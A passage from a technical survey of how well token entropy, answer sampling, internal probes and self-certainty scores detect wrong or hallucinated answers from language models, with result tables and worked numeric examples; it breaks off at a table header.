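Training added about 7 points on TriviaQA and 4 on WebQuestions, which was not used in training. The plain mean also fell by 12 points from TriviaQA to WebQuestions. It has no fitted weights, so the drop must come from the questions or the marking. A model marked the answers, and it agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of a sample of 1,333.

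Fitting weights requires answers that someone has already marked. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, propose a combination of mean and maximum that has no weights to fit, the Calibrated Entropy Score:

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F_0(\bar{h}) \cdot F_0(h_{\max})}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the mean token entropy of the response, and $h_{\max}$ is the maximum. $F_0(x)$ is the share of token entropies in a reference set of earlier responses that are at most $x$. The reference set can be limited to responses marked correct or, if nobody has marked them, include all responses. A higher score means a more doubtful answer. For the 427 example, the mean is 0.264 nats and the maximum is 0.693. If 70% of the reference entropies are at most 0.264 and 90% are at most 0.693, the score is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.9}$, or 0.79.

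Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight sets of questions, with 500 responses for each model on each set. The newest model, GPT-4.1, is well behind today's leading models. The table shows AUROCs for two of the ten models, using unmarked reference responses. "Length-normalised" refers to their simpler score, length-normalised entropy.

| Questions | Llama 3 8B, CES | Llama 3 8B, length-normalised | GPT-4o mini, CES | GPT-4o mini, length-normalised |
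|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.727 | 0.636 | 0.622 |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 0.568 | 0.574 | 0.700 | 0.696 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.584 | 0.582 | 0.698 | 0.690 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 0.627 | 0.606 | 0.621 | 0.601 |

Over all eight sets, the combined score's AUROC is higher than the simpler score's by an average of 0.005 for Llama and 0.004 for GPT-4o mini, much less than the uncertainty in any single figure. The simpler score has the same AUROC as perplexity in all 16 cases, so it is probably mean surprisal rather than mean token entropy. If so, we can't tell from the table how much adding the maximum improves on mean entropy alone. The combination also had the best average rank in a comparison of 44 ways to summarize the token entropies, which is better evidence for it.

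For short factual answers, the combination has little to work with. When an answer is one token long, its mean and maximum are the same, so the score ranks answers exactly as plain entropy does. Villani and colleagues warn that the method weakens below ten tokens. They also prove a limit on how often it flags a right answer, which under their assumptions is at most

$$\exp\left(\frac{-2m(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{(\ln d)^2}\right)$$

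where $m$ is the number of tokens, $d$ the size of the vocabulary, $\mu_0$ the average entropy in right answers and $\mu$ a higher value that helps to set the threshold. With five tokens, a vocabulary of 131,072 and a gap of 0.5 nats between $\mu$ and $\mu_0$, the limit is 98%. A guarantee that the filter will flag no more than 98% of right answers is worth almost nothing.

### Probabilities of complete answers

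In *Probabilities Are All You Need*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) score complete answers with the lower bound on entropy that Singh and Strouse used for tokens. They generate ten answers to a question, compute the probability of each and keep those whose probability reaches a chosen cut-off. For example, if a model gives 427 and 437 a probability of 0.49 each and 327 a probability of 0.02, a cut-off of 0.4 keeps 427 and 437. The score is then 0.713 nats, while the true answer-level entropy is 0.777 nats. If the cut-off keeps only one answer, the score is that answer's surprisal.

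Across five open models and three question sets, this method had an average AUROC of 0.739. The surprisal of the most probable answer reached 0.715 by itself, while an entropy estimate that averaged over all ten answers and corrected for length reached only 0.595. Two thirds of the method's total gain over surprisal came from Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. The median gain over the 15 combinations of model and question set was 0.007, so for most of these models the probability of the top answer was nearly as good a filter, as expected if the models are well calibrated. Nguyen and colleagues tuned the cut-off on 100 marked questions for each combination, and the best values ranged from 0.05 to 0.90.

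### Questions that need knowledge and questions that need reasoning

If a model spreads probability across answers because it lacks knowledge, entropy should work better on questions that test knowledge. *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) tested this on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, most with ten options. The models answered with the number of an option, and the researchers computed the entropy of that number. A separate model judged whether each question required complex reasoning and how many steps it took. The table gives the AUROCs.

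| Questions | Phi-4 | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Physics | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| No complex reasoning | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Complex reasoning | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Few steps | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
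| Many steps | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Entropy did better on knowledge questions for all four models, but only by 0.03 to 0.07. The gap between questions with few and many steps was slightly larger, at 0.05 to 0.10. The choice of model mattered more than the type of question or the number of steps. Entropy was nearly useless for Mistral on the whole set and worse than chance on physics, chemistry and engineering, while for Qwen 72B it was moderately good everywhere. A question's subject also doesn't reliably indicate its type, since entropy did badly on law for every model except Mistral.

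Separation improved with size within the Qwen family, from 0.70 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.77 at 72 billion. But it was better for the smallest Qwen model than for Phi-4 or Mistral, which are many times larger, so size can't predict how well entropy will work on a model from another family. All four models were overconfident at their lowest entropies, the range a filter accepts.

### Individual facts in a longer text

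The evidence against entropy is strongest for responses that contain many facts. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) divided 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units, such as a name or a date, about 15% of which were false. They averaged the token entropy over each unit and tested whether high values identified the false ones.

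With probabilities from Llama 3 8B, the AUROC was 0.57. At the threshold that best balanced missed errors against false alarms, entropy flagged 86% of the false units, but only 17% of the units it flagged were false. At those rates, someone checking the flagged units in a text with 1,000 units, 150 of them false, would have to review about 760 units, or three quarters of the text. Those would include 129 of the false units and some 630 of the 850 correct ones.

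Correct details can have high entropy when several true things could come next. In the published version of the study, *HalluEntity* (2025), Yeh and colleagues give the example of a sentence that lists an actress's films. The films could come in any order, so the model spreads probability over several titles, and the entropy is high although every title is correct. A direct question removes most of this freedom. A question about the year of one film, for example, has at most one right answer. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 0.57 here and the figures above 0.7 on trivia.

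The test is also harder than normal use of a filter, because ChatGPT wrote the text and other models supplied the entropies. A biography can contain an error where ChatGPT's entropy was high but Llama's is low. Yeh and colleagues tried 17 models as the source of the entropies and found that the choice of model mattered less than the choice of score. Focus reached an AUROC of 0.78. It combines entropy with surprisal, scores only keywords, adjusts for rare words and carries uncertainty forward from earlier words. Of the units it flagged, 38% were actually false, and it caught 66% of the errors.

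More recent detectors have improved on this mainly by raising fewer false alarms. *Enoki* (2026) describes a system that extracts facts from a text and verifies them. On the same biographies, its best version had an AUROC of 0.797, and GPT-5.2, prompted to find the errors, had 0.776, both close to Focus's score. The area under the precision–recall curve, which gives more weight to false alarms when errors are rare, was 0.55 for *Enoki*'s system, 0.40 for Focus and 0.37 for GPT-5.2.

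### Classifiers that read the model's internal state

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is wrong. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to recognize invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. On long responses from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87. Training small additions to the model along with the probe raised this to 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.71. The probes also clearly beat the other baselines, including token entropy.

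These margins depend on imperfect labels, which Claude 4 Sonnet assigned to the training and test data by searching the web. In a check with planted errors, it caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

Ostmeier and colleagues use entropy too, but not the entropy of the next token. An attention head is a component that sets how heavily each token draws on the tokens before it. Its weights add up to 1, so they have an entropy:

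$$H_2 = -\ln \sum_j a_j^2$$

Here $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$. The entropy is zero when all the attention is on one token and 0.693 nats when it is split evenly between two. Ostmeier and colleagues averaged this entropy over the answer for every head in the model and trained a classifier on the results, using up to 50,000 marked answers from each of three question sets. The classifier beat the best untrained score by 0.07 to 0.21, and it beat mean token entropy, one of those untrained scores, by at least as much.

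Some of this advantage disappears on unfamiliar questions. The attention classifier's average AUROC was 0.88 on the kind of questions it was trained on and 0.76 on the other two sets. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, found a similar drop on medical exam questions. Their probes averaged 0.775 on new questions from the same exam, but scored 0.12 lower on a second collection and 0.21 lower on a third, where they were barely better than chance. Token entropy needs no training, so it has no such loss, although its performance also varies between collections.

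Mishra and colleagues also report that their probes beat mean token entropy by 13 to 31 points, and that entropy scored as low as 0.46 for Llama 3 8B. That comparison is of little use for judging entropy as a filter, because their models judged whether a given answer was correct instead of answering the questions themselves. If a model gives one verdict a probability of 0.98 and the other 0.02, the entropy is 0.098 nats whether the likelier verdict is "Yes" or "No". Low entropy would then show that the model is sure of its verdict, not that the answer is correct. The probability of "Yes", which depends on the verdict, had average AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.77 and matched the probes on the two larger models.

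### Dates, counts and quantities

In their main results, none of these studies reports a separate AUROC for entropy on dates, counts or quantities. The option numbers in Sychev and colleagues' test are only labels, so if option 1 is a torque ratio of 2.26, the entropy of the "1" measures uncertainty about which option to choose, not about the digits of 2.26.

DROP comes closest to testing numeric answers, because its questions often require counting, adding or comparing figures in a passage. The Calibrated Entropy Score was a weak filter for both models on DROP, with AUROCs of 0.627 and 0.621. But the passage supplies the facts, so the models don't have to recall them, and Villani and colleagues don't separate numeric answers from names.

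In the biographies, 36.2% of number words belonged to false units, compared with 30.9% of proper nouns and 33.6% of other nouns, so numbers do need checking. False details were also most common at the end of sentences, where years often appear. Among the last six words of a sentence, 36% were false, compared with 9% of the first six. The models' uncertainty, however, was highest at the start of a sentence and fell as the sentence went on, so a threshold that suits the whole text will miss more errors near the end.

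Years also suit the first-token score poorly, because their first digits are easy to get right. With tokens of up to three digits, 1987 becomes 198 and 7, so the first token covers the decade but not the year. Obeso and colleagues make a related point about "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong. They give each detail the score of the token that seems most likely to be wrong. For entropy, the same rule would use the highest entropy among the date's tokens, but they tested the rule only with probes.

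Marking can also hide errors in dates. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer exceeds 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the reference is "9 March 1941" and the model writes "9 March 1942", two of the three words match and the overlap is 0.67. The wrong date counts as correct, so flagging it counts against the score.

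## Is it better to sample several answers and measure how much they differ?

A filter can sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree, instead of examining the probabilities behind one response. This takes several times as much computation. It was little better than the entropy of the first token on short trivia questions, but it can be much better on calculations, because each response contains a new derivation.

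In the earlier example of 12 × 2 × 5, the final digits have almost no entropy whether the model ends at 120 or 130. But if we sampled ten complete responses, about five would end at each number, which would reveal the uncertainty about the first product.

### From ten responses to one score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate several responses to the same question independently, at a temperature above zero.
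2. Extract the final number from each response.
3. Convert the numbers to one format and unit, so that 1,000 becomes 1000 and 3 km becomes 3000 m.
4. Group equal values, and divide the size of each group by the number of responses.
5. Compute the entropy of these shares.

Suppose ten responses give 42 six times, 42.0 once and 48 three times. Before grouping, the shares are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3:

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) = 0.90$$

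After grouping, 42 has a share of 0.7 and 48 has 0.3:

$$H = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) = 0.61$$

A filter with a limit of 0.7 nats would reject the question if the answers are not grouped and accept it if they are, although the model's uncertainty about the value is the same in both cases.

Extraction can also introduce errors. A rule that takes the last number in a response returns 5 instead of 120 from "The chickens lay 120 eggs in 5 days". Responses without a number need their own group, because if they were dropped, a sample of nine refusals and one 42 would have zero entropy.

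The sampling temperature also affects the entropy, so a limit chosen at one temperature will not suit another. If the choice between 42 and 48 depends on a single token with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, sampling at a temperature of 0.4 changes them to 0.89 and 0.11, and the entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.34 nats.

All the sampled answers to a question share one entropy score. If nine of ten answers are 42, the entropy is low, but a user shown the tenth gets a different number. The filter should return the most common answer (a majority vote) or check that the answer it returns belongs to the largest group.

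### From 200 samples to groups of meaning

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They expected a model to give much the same answer every time if it had learned the answer, and various invented ones if it had not. They sampled 200 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and averaged each answer's total surprisal, which estimates the entropy over complete token sequences. On TriviaQA, entropy was lower on average for the questions that their 52-billion-parameter model answered correctly.

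On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the AUROC fell as models grew. Larger models solved harder problems but often wrote many different correct programs, so high entropy no longer meant that the model didn't know the answer. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that the measure is not robust, especially for larger models. This is less of a problem for numeric answers, because a sum has one right value however many derivations lead to it. But the same number can be written in different ways, and their method did not group equivalent answers, so it would treat 42 and 42.0 as different.

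Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning before computing entropy. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question and grouped answers that implied each other, as judged by GPT-3.5. They then added up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computed the entropy over the groups. A discrete version, which uses only the size of each group, worked about as well and needs no token probabilities.

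"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, including SVAMP, a set of elementary arithmetic word problems. Averaged over all 30 combinations, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, had an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without grouping. Both scores use repeated samples, so the difference of 0.10 is the gain from grouping, not from sampling. The average is only indirect evidence about arithmetic, because the other four sets contain factual questions. Grouping probably also adds less for bare numbers, which leave less room for rewording than the full sentences the models wrote in these tests.

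Grouping by meaning can also split answers that should stay together. In one example, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year, but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. A model that alternates between 3.14 and 3.14159 would cause the same problem unless the prompt fixes the number of decimal places.

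### Sampling against token entropy on the same questions

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, a test of 21 uncertainty scores. One of the simplest scores is the number of different meanings among the samples. The table shows AUROCs for three small models.

| Questions | Model | Mean token entropy | Semantic entropy | Number of distinct answers |
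|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, with reasoning | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.657 | 0.742 | 0.871 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | Qwen3-4B | 0.609 | 0.735 | 0.860 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.540 | 0.609 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, with reasoning | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.672 | 0.806 | 0.846 |
| TriviaQA, with reasoning | Qwen3-4B | 0.648 | 0.862 | 0.878 |
| TriviaQA, answer only | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.694 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
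| TriviaQA, answer only | Qwen3-4B | 0.825 | 0.753 | 0.757 |

On grade-school maths, counting distinct answers beats mean token entropy by 0.21 and 0.25 for the Qwen models, a larger gain than any choice of which tokens to average has produced on calculations. This may be because reasoning moves the uncertainty out of the answer tokens and into the choice of derivation. The trivia results for these two models fit this explanation. When they answer directly, sampling does no better than token entropy for the smaller model and worse for the larger one, but when they reason first, sampling is ahead by 0.17 and 0.23. Llama 3.2 1B does not show this pattern, since sampling leads by about 0.2 on trivia with or without reasoning.

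A plain count of distinct answers beats semantic entropy on maths, which is odd because the count ignores how many samples gave each answer. The likely cause is that semantic entropy weights responses by probability. The probability of a long response depends mostly on the wording of its derivation, and two derivations can differ in probability by many orders of magnitude, so one response can take nearly all the weight regardless of the other nine. When the models answered trivia questions directly, the two scores were almost equal. The discrete version of semantic entropy is therefore the safer choice for numbers that follow a derivation.

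Sampling did not help when models could hardly do the task. The Qwen models were nearly always wrong when they answered GSM8K without reasoning, and neither token entropy nor the count of distinct answers was noticeably better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On HumanEval, the count had an AUROC of only 0.46 for Qwen3-4B with reasoning, which is consistent with the objection that correct programs can vary.

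### Agreement, entropy or the gap between the top two

Entropy is only one way to summarize a set of sampled answers. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared three:

- Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer.
- The gap is that share minus the share of the second most common answer.
- Normalized entropy is 1 minus the entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of distinct answers.

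For seven samples of 42 and three of 48, agreement is 0.7, the gap is 0.4 and normalized entropy gives a confidence of 0.12.

Agreement, the gap between the top two answers, and normalized entropy can disagree about which question's answer is safer to trust. In one of the paper's examples, the top answer has 50% of the samples in each of two cases. In the first case a single rival has 49%, and in the second, nine rivals share the other half evenly. Agreement is 0.5 in both. The gap rises from 0.01 to 0.44, so it favours the second case. The normalized entropy score, where higher means more confident, falls from 0.67 to 0.22, so it favours the first. If the model were calibrated, its top answer would be right half the time in both cases, and agreement would be the correct score.

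Normalization can raise the confidence score even when the samples disagree more. If the three samples of 48 become 46, 48 and 50, the plain entropy rises from 0.61 to 0.94 nats, but the normalized confidence also rises, from 0.12 to 0.32, because the number of distinct answers has doubled. Ten samples split evenly between two numbers get a confidence of zero, the same as ten samples that are all different. A filter can avoid this by using plain entropy.

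Lyu and colleagues drew 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.4, using eleven models and nine datasets, four of them maths word problems (including GSM8K and SVAMP). They compared methods by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The table shows averages over all tasks. The last column gives the score of the best method that did not use agreement among samples, such as asking the model how confident it is.

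| Model | Agreement | Normalized entropy | Gap | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.154 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.271 |
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| Llama 70B | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.252 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.183 | 0.205 | 0.191 | 0.324 |

All three measures beat the alternatives, and the differences among them are small. Agreement did best for Codex and most of the open models, and worst for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Lyu and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback is responsible. Only one pair of models, two versions of OLMo 7B, differed solely in this training, and agreement was the best measure before it and the worst after it. Overconfidence would explain the change, because the gap can never exceed agreement and so gives lower confidences, which helps when a model's answers agree more often than they should.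 However, these results are weak grounds for choosing a measure for a filter, because the Brier score combines ranking with calibration, and a filter with a threshold only needs the answers ranked correctly.

Lyu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a filter test on maths, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on GSM8K. They tuned a threshold on one set of questions and used it to label answers to other questions as right or wrong. Entropy and the gap did equally well. Their F1 scores, which balance missed errors against false alarms, were more than twice those from asking the models to state their confidence.

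### When an approximate number will do

Answer-level entropy, like token entropy, does not measure how far apart the candidates are. Samples of 99, 100 and 101 have an entropy of 1.10 nats, and so do samples of 1, 100 and 10,000. The standard deviation is 0.8 for the first set and about 4,690 for the second, or 0.8% and 139% of their respective means.

Grouping nearby values is a weaker fix. With a tolerance of 1, 99 matches 100 and 100 matches 101, but 99 does not match 101. If the software compares each new answer with the first member of each group, as semantic entropy does, the entropy depends on the order of the answers. Starting with 100 gives one group and zero entropy, while starting with 99 gives two groups and 0.64 nats.

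*A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* (2026), a forum post by an engineering manager, describes a small test of relative spread. The question was how many hours of play a sports league had in the season ending in 2023. No website lists the answer, so the models had to look up the number of games and calculate it. Four recent models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, answered five times for each of eight leagues with web search on, and the whole test was run twice. The post defines stability as 1 minus the standard deviation divided by the mean, and accuracy as 1 minus the relative error. Over the 64 sets of five answers, stability explained 94% of the variation in average accuracy, but the models' stated confidence had no useful relation to it.

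Stability and accuracy are related partly because of how the post measures them. If four answers are exactly right and the fifth is 50% too high, that error lowers both the stability and the average accuracy. The post also scores the average of five answers, while a user may want to know how accurate a single answer is. It covers only one type of question and eight leagues, so the result justifies testing relative spread elsewhere but doesn't establish a general rule.

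Relative spread also fails on some kinds of numbers. The years 1900 and 2000 differ by a century, but their standard deviation is under 3% of their mean. Temperatures or profits can average close to zero, which makes the ratio of standard deviation to mean enormous. Absolute spread suits these cases better. A single answer in the wrong unit, such as 427 million alongside nine answers of 427, can make any standard deviation huge, so the median and the range of the middle half of the answers are safer summaries.

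### Reading the spread without sampling

The model may hold information about this spread before it writes the first digit. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested this in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*. They prompted Llama 2 7B with series of numbers and sampled 100 next values for each series. They trained a probe to predict the distribution of those samples from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. The probe first predicts the order of magnitude and then the value at that scale, so that the largest numbers don't dominate training.

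The probe estimates seven quantiles, from 2.5% to 97.5%, which supply a median and several intervals. For a quantile level $\tau$, a predicted value $q$ and a sampled value $y$, the training loss is

$$L = \max\big(\tau(y-q),\; (1-\tau)(q-y)\big)$$

At the 95% level, a prediction that is 1 too low has a loss of 0.95, and one that is 1 too high has a loss of 0.05. The average loss is therefore smallest when about 95% of the samples lie below the prediction $q$.

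On artificial series, the 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the model's samples, and the 50% intervals contained 48.2% to 52.7%. A related probe for the mean predicted the true next value about as well as the average of 20 to 25 samples. On real series (such as passenger and birth counts), the 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the samples when the probe had trained on the same collections, 82.1% on collections it had not seen, and 67.7% when it had trained only on artificial series.

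These percentages measure how often the intervals contain the model's own samples, not how often they contain the true value. An interval can match the model's distribution perfectly and still miss the right number. The probe therefore measures the same spread as sampling with less computation, but has the same limitation. It also needs access to the model's activations and must be retrained for each model, using data from the sampling it is meant to replace. Piskorz and colleagues tested continuations of number series, so the results may not hold for word problems or factual questions.

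### What more samples cost, and what they cannot find

Ten samples take about ten times as many generated tokens as one, so a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens per response would generate about 100,000 for a single number. Fewer samples may be enough. In tests with GPT-3.5, Lyu and colleagues found that three to five samples gave much better confidence estimates than one, and that the improvement usually levelled off after 15 to 20. However, a small sample often shows no disagreement even when the model is moderately uncertain. If a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.9, five samples all agree on it 59% of the time, and ten samples 35% of the time.

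*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) presents a method that needs fewer samples. It keeps a range of possible distributions over meanings, narrows that range with each sample, and averages the entropy over what remains. It also uses the fact that a meaning is at least as probable as all the distinct texts already seen to express it, taken together. If the model writes "42" and gave that text a probability of 0.8, all other answers together have at most 0.2, so even one sample is informative. Sampling stops once the estimate is precise enough, so harder questions get more samples. The method matched the AUROC of standard semantic entropy with 59% of the samples. The reduction may be smaller for calculated answers, because any one long derivation has a tiny probability and so barely raises the minimum probability of its answer.

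Numeric answers also take less computation to compare than sentences do. Comparing the meanings of ten sentences can require a language model to judge up to 45 pairs, but ordinary software can check whether two numbers are equal.

Taking more samples does not reveal an error that the model makes every time. The samples are drawn independently, but they share the model's training, the prompt and any misreading of the question. If the model gives a wrong number a probability of 0.95, about 950 of 1,000 samples will contain that number. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claims to errors that vary between samples, and exclude misconceptions learned from training data and systematic failures of reasoning.

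When more capable models are wrong, they may be more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Ou and colleagues found that when models answered TriviaQA directly, counting distinct answers had an AUROC of only 0.57 for DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model they tested, compared with 0.83 for Llama 3.2 3B. Repeated wrong answers would produce this result, but one large model is not enough to establish a trend.

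In sports questions about the least documented leagues, some models did not look up the number of games and guessed too high every time, so their five answers were close together but wrong. The forum post therefore recommends first asking the model a simple question about the same league with web search off, and not relying on agreement if it cannot answer. Rewording the question between samples, which Farquhar and colleagues suggest as an extension, could expose answers that depend on one phrasing, but not a wrong figure that the model has learned and repeats under every phrasing.

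## Can entropy pick the best of several answers?

Entropy is a poor guide for choosing among several sampled answers to a question. In the most direct test, the response with the lowest entropy was right about as often as a randomly chosen one. Majority voting is far more dependable. Confidence scores can improve a majority vote, usually by about one percentage point, but the methods that do this use scores other than entropy.

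### Three rules for choosing

Suppose a model answers 7 × 61 five times. One response ends in 427, which is right, and has the lowest mean token entropy. The other four end in 437. There are three common rules for choosing an answer:

1. **Lowest entropy.** Compute the mean token entropy of each response and return the answer from the lowest. This is a form of best-of-N selection, and here it returns 427.
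2. **Majority vote.** Group the final numbers as for answer-level entropy, and return the value with the most responses. Here 437 wins by four to one.
3. **Weighted vote.** Give each response a weight that rises with its confidence, add up the weights behind each value and return the value with the largest total.

If the 427 has a weight of 2 and each 437 a weight of 1, the weighted vote still returns 437, by 4 to 2. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues use this case to show that a vote's accuracy is a poor measure of the quality of the score behind it. The ranking is perfect, because the only right response, 427, has the best score. If one of the wrong responses had the weight of 2 instead, the ranking would be worse than chance, but 437 would still win, by 5 to 1.

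To change the outcome, the right response would need a weight above 4, so the formula for the weights matters as much as the ranking. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, turn a confidence score $c_i$ into a weight with an adjustable temperature $T$:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

This temperature is separate from the sampling temperature. With scores of 2 and 1, the right response weighs $e^{1/T}$ times as much as each wrong one. At $T = 1$ it loses to the four wrong responses combined, 2.72 to 4, and at $T = 0.5$ it wins, 7.39 to 4. A very high temperature makes all weights equal, which gives a majority vote. A temperature near zero leaves only the most confident response.

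All three rules rely on some answers repeating. If ten estimates of a city's population are all different, the majority vote has no winner and the weighted vote returns the most confident response. The median is then a more sensible choice.

### Self-certainty and Borda voting

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, looked for a score that would pick good responses without a separate model to judge them. They settled on self-certainty:

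$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\ln\big(V\,p_{ij}\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, $V$ is the vocabulary size, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of vocabulary token $j$ at position $i$. The score is zero if every distribution is uniform.

Because self-certainty counts unlikely tokens as heavily as likely ones, it can differ sharply from entropy, even in an invented vocabulary of three tokens:

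| Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.112 | 1.98 |
| 0.98, 0.019999, 0.000001 | 0.098 | 4.82 |
| 0.5, 0.499999, 0.000001 | 0.693 | 3.97 |

From the first row to the second, entropy barely changes but self-certainty more than doubles. Self-certainty is also higher for the even split in the last row than for the 98% favourite in the first, because one token in the last row has almost no probability. It would therefore be a strange way to score a single digit, but Kang and colleagues average it over whole responses.

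Kang and colleagues compared self-certainty with entropy, perplexity and two other measures on LiveBench-Math, a set of maths problems published after the release of the model they tested, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model wrote 64 responses to each problem at a temperature of 0.6, and each measure chose one response from the first 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. From 16 responses upwards, the measures that use the whole distribution, including entropy, generally beat perplexity. Self-certainty kept improving at 32 and 64, while the accuracy of the others levelled off or fell after 16. The paper shows the entropy results only as a curve, so it is uncertain exactly how far entropy trailed self-certainty.

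Length may explain part of the difference. In the same responses, every measure except self-certainty tended to give longer responses higher confidence, and wrong answers are often longer. Perplexity also favoured responses that never reached an answer, for instance because the model had started repeating itself. Repeated text is easy to predict, so entropy probably has the same weakness. The comparison left out responses without an extractable answer, and anyone who selects by entropy should do the same.

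Self-certainty picked better answers than chance but worse ones than a majority vote. The table gives accuracy in percent for the same Llama model. The "first answer" column shows the accuracy of a single response.

| Questions | Responses | First answer | Highest self-certainty | Majority vote | Borda vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 8 | 17.66 | 20.87 | 22.50 | 23.69 |
| LiveBench-Math | 32 | 17.66 | 22.01 | 26.25 | 26.69 |
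| GSM8K | 8 | 82.08 | 87.32 | 89.42 | 89.57 |
| GSM8K | 64 | 82.08 | 88.90 | 90.99 | 90.95 |
| MATH | 8 | 49.08 | 54.63 | 58.60 | 59.04 |
| MATH | 64 | 49.09 | 56.70 | 63.40 | 64.10 |

On MATH, self-certainty trailed the majority vote by 4.0 points with 8 responses and by 6.7 points with 64. Extra responses improve a majority vote more than they improve the choice of the single most confident response.

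The last column combines the two. Borda voting ranks the $N$ responses by confidence and gives the response at rank $r$ this many votes:

$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p$$

With $p = 0$ the method is a majority vote, and with a very large $p$ only the top response counts. In the 7 × 61 example, the 427 ranks first of five. It loses 5 to 10 with $p = 1$ and 25 to 30 with $p = 2$, but wins 125 to 100 with $p = 3$. Kang and colleagues found that the best $p$ on MATH rose from 0.5 with 8 responses to 1.2 with 64. They suggest 0.3 for up to 16 responses and 1.2 for 32 or more, and the table uses these settings. At such values a four-to-one majority always wins, so confidence mostly decides close votes. This explains why the gains over a majority vote are so small. The gains may also be slightly overstated, since the suggested settings come partly from the same test questions.

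Choosing the answer whose supporting responses have the highest average self-certainty works poorly. Accuracy on MATH is 46.92% with 8 responses and only 32.94% with 64, well below the accuracy of a single response. The average ignores how many responses gave each answer, so an answer that occurs once with an unusually high score can be chosen over one that occurs 40 times. Larger samples contain more of these rare, high-scoring answers.

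### Returning the lowest-entropy response

*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025) contains the plainest test of entropy. The paper examines whether good reasoning spreads its information evenly, and uses the lowest-entropy response as a baseline. Three open reasoning models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered four sets of maths problems, with five responses to each problem.

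Across the 12 combinations of model and problem set, the lowest-entropy response was more accurate than the average response in three, equally accurate in three and less accurate in six. Overall, it was less accurate by an average of half a percentage point. The largest gain was from 40% to 48% on AIME 2025, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The largest drop was from 67% to 60% on the same problems, for Qwen3-8B.

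For Qwen3-8B, a larger choice of responses made the result worse. The table gives accuracy in percent on AIME.

| Responses per problem | Average response | Lowest entropy | Highest self-certainty | Fewest jumps in entropy |
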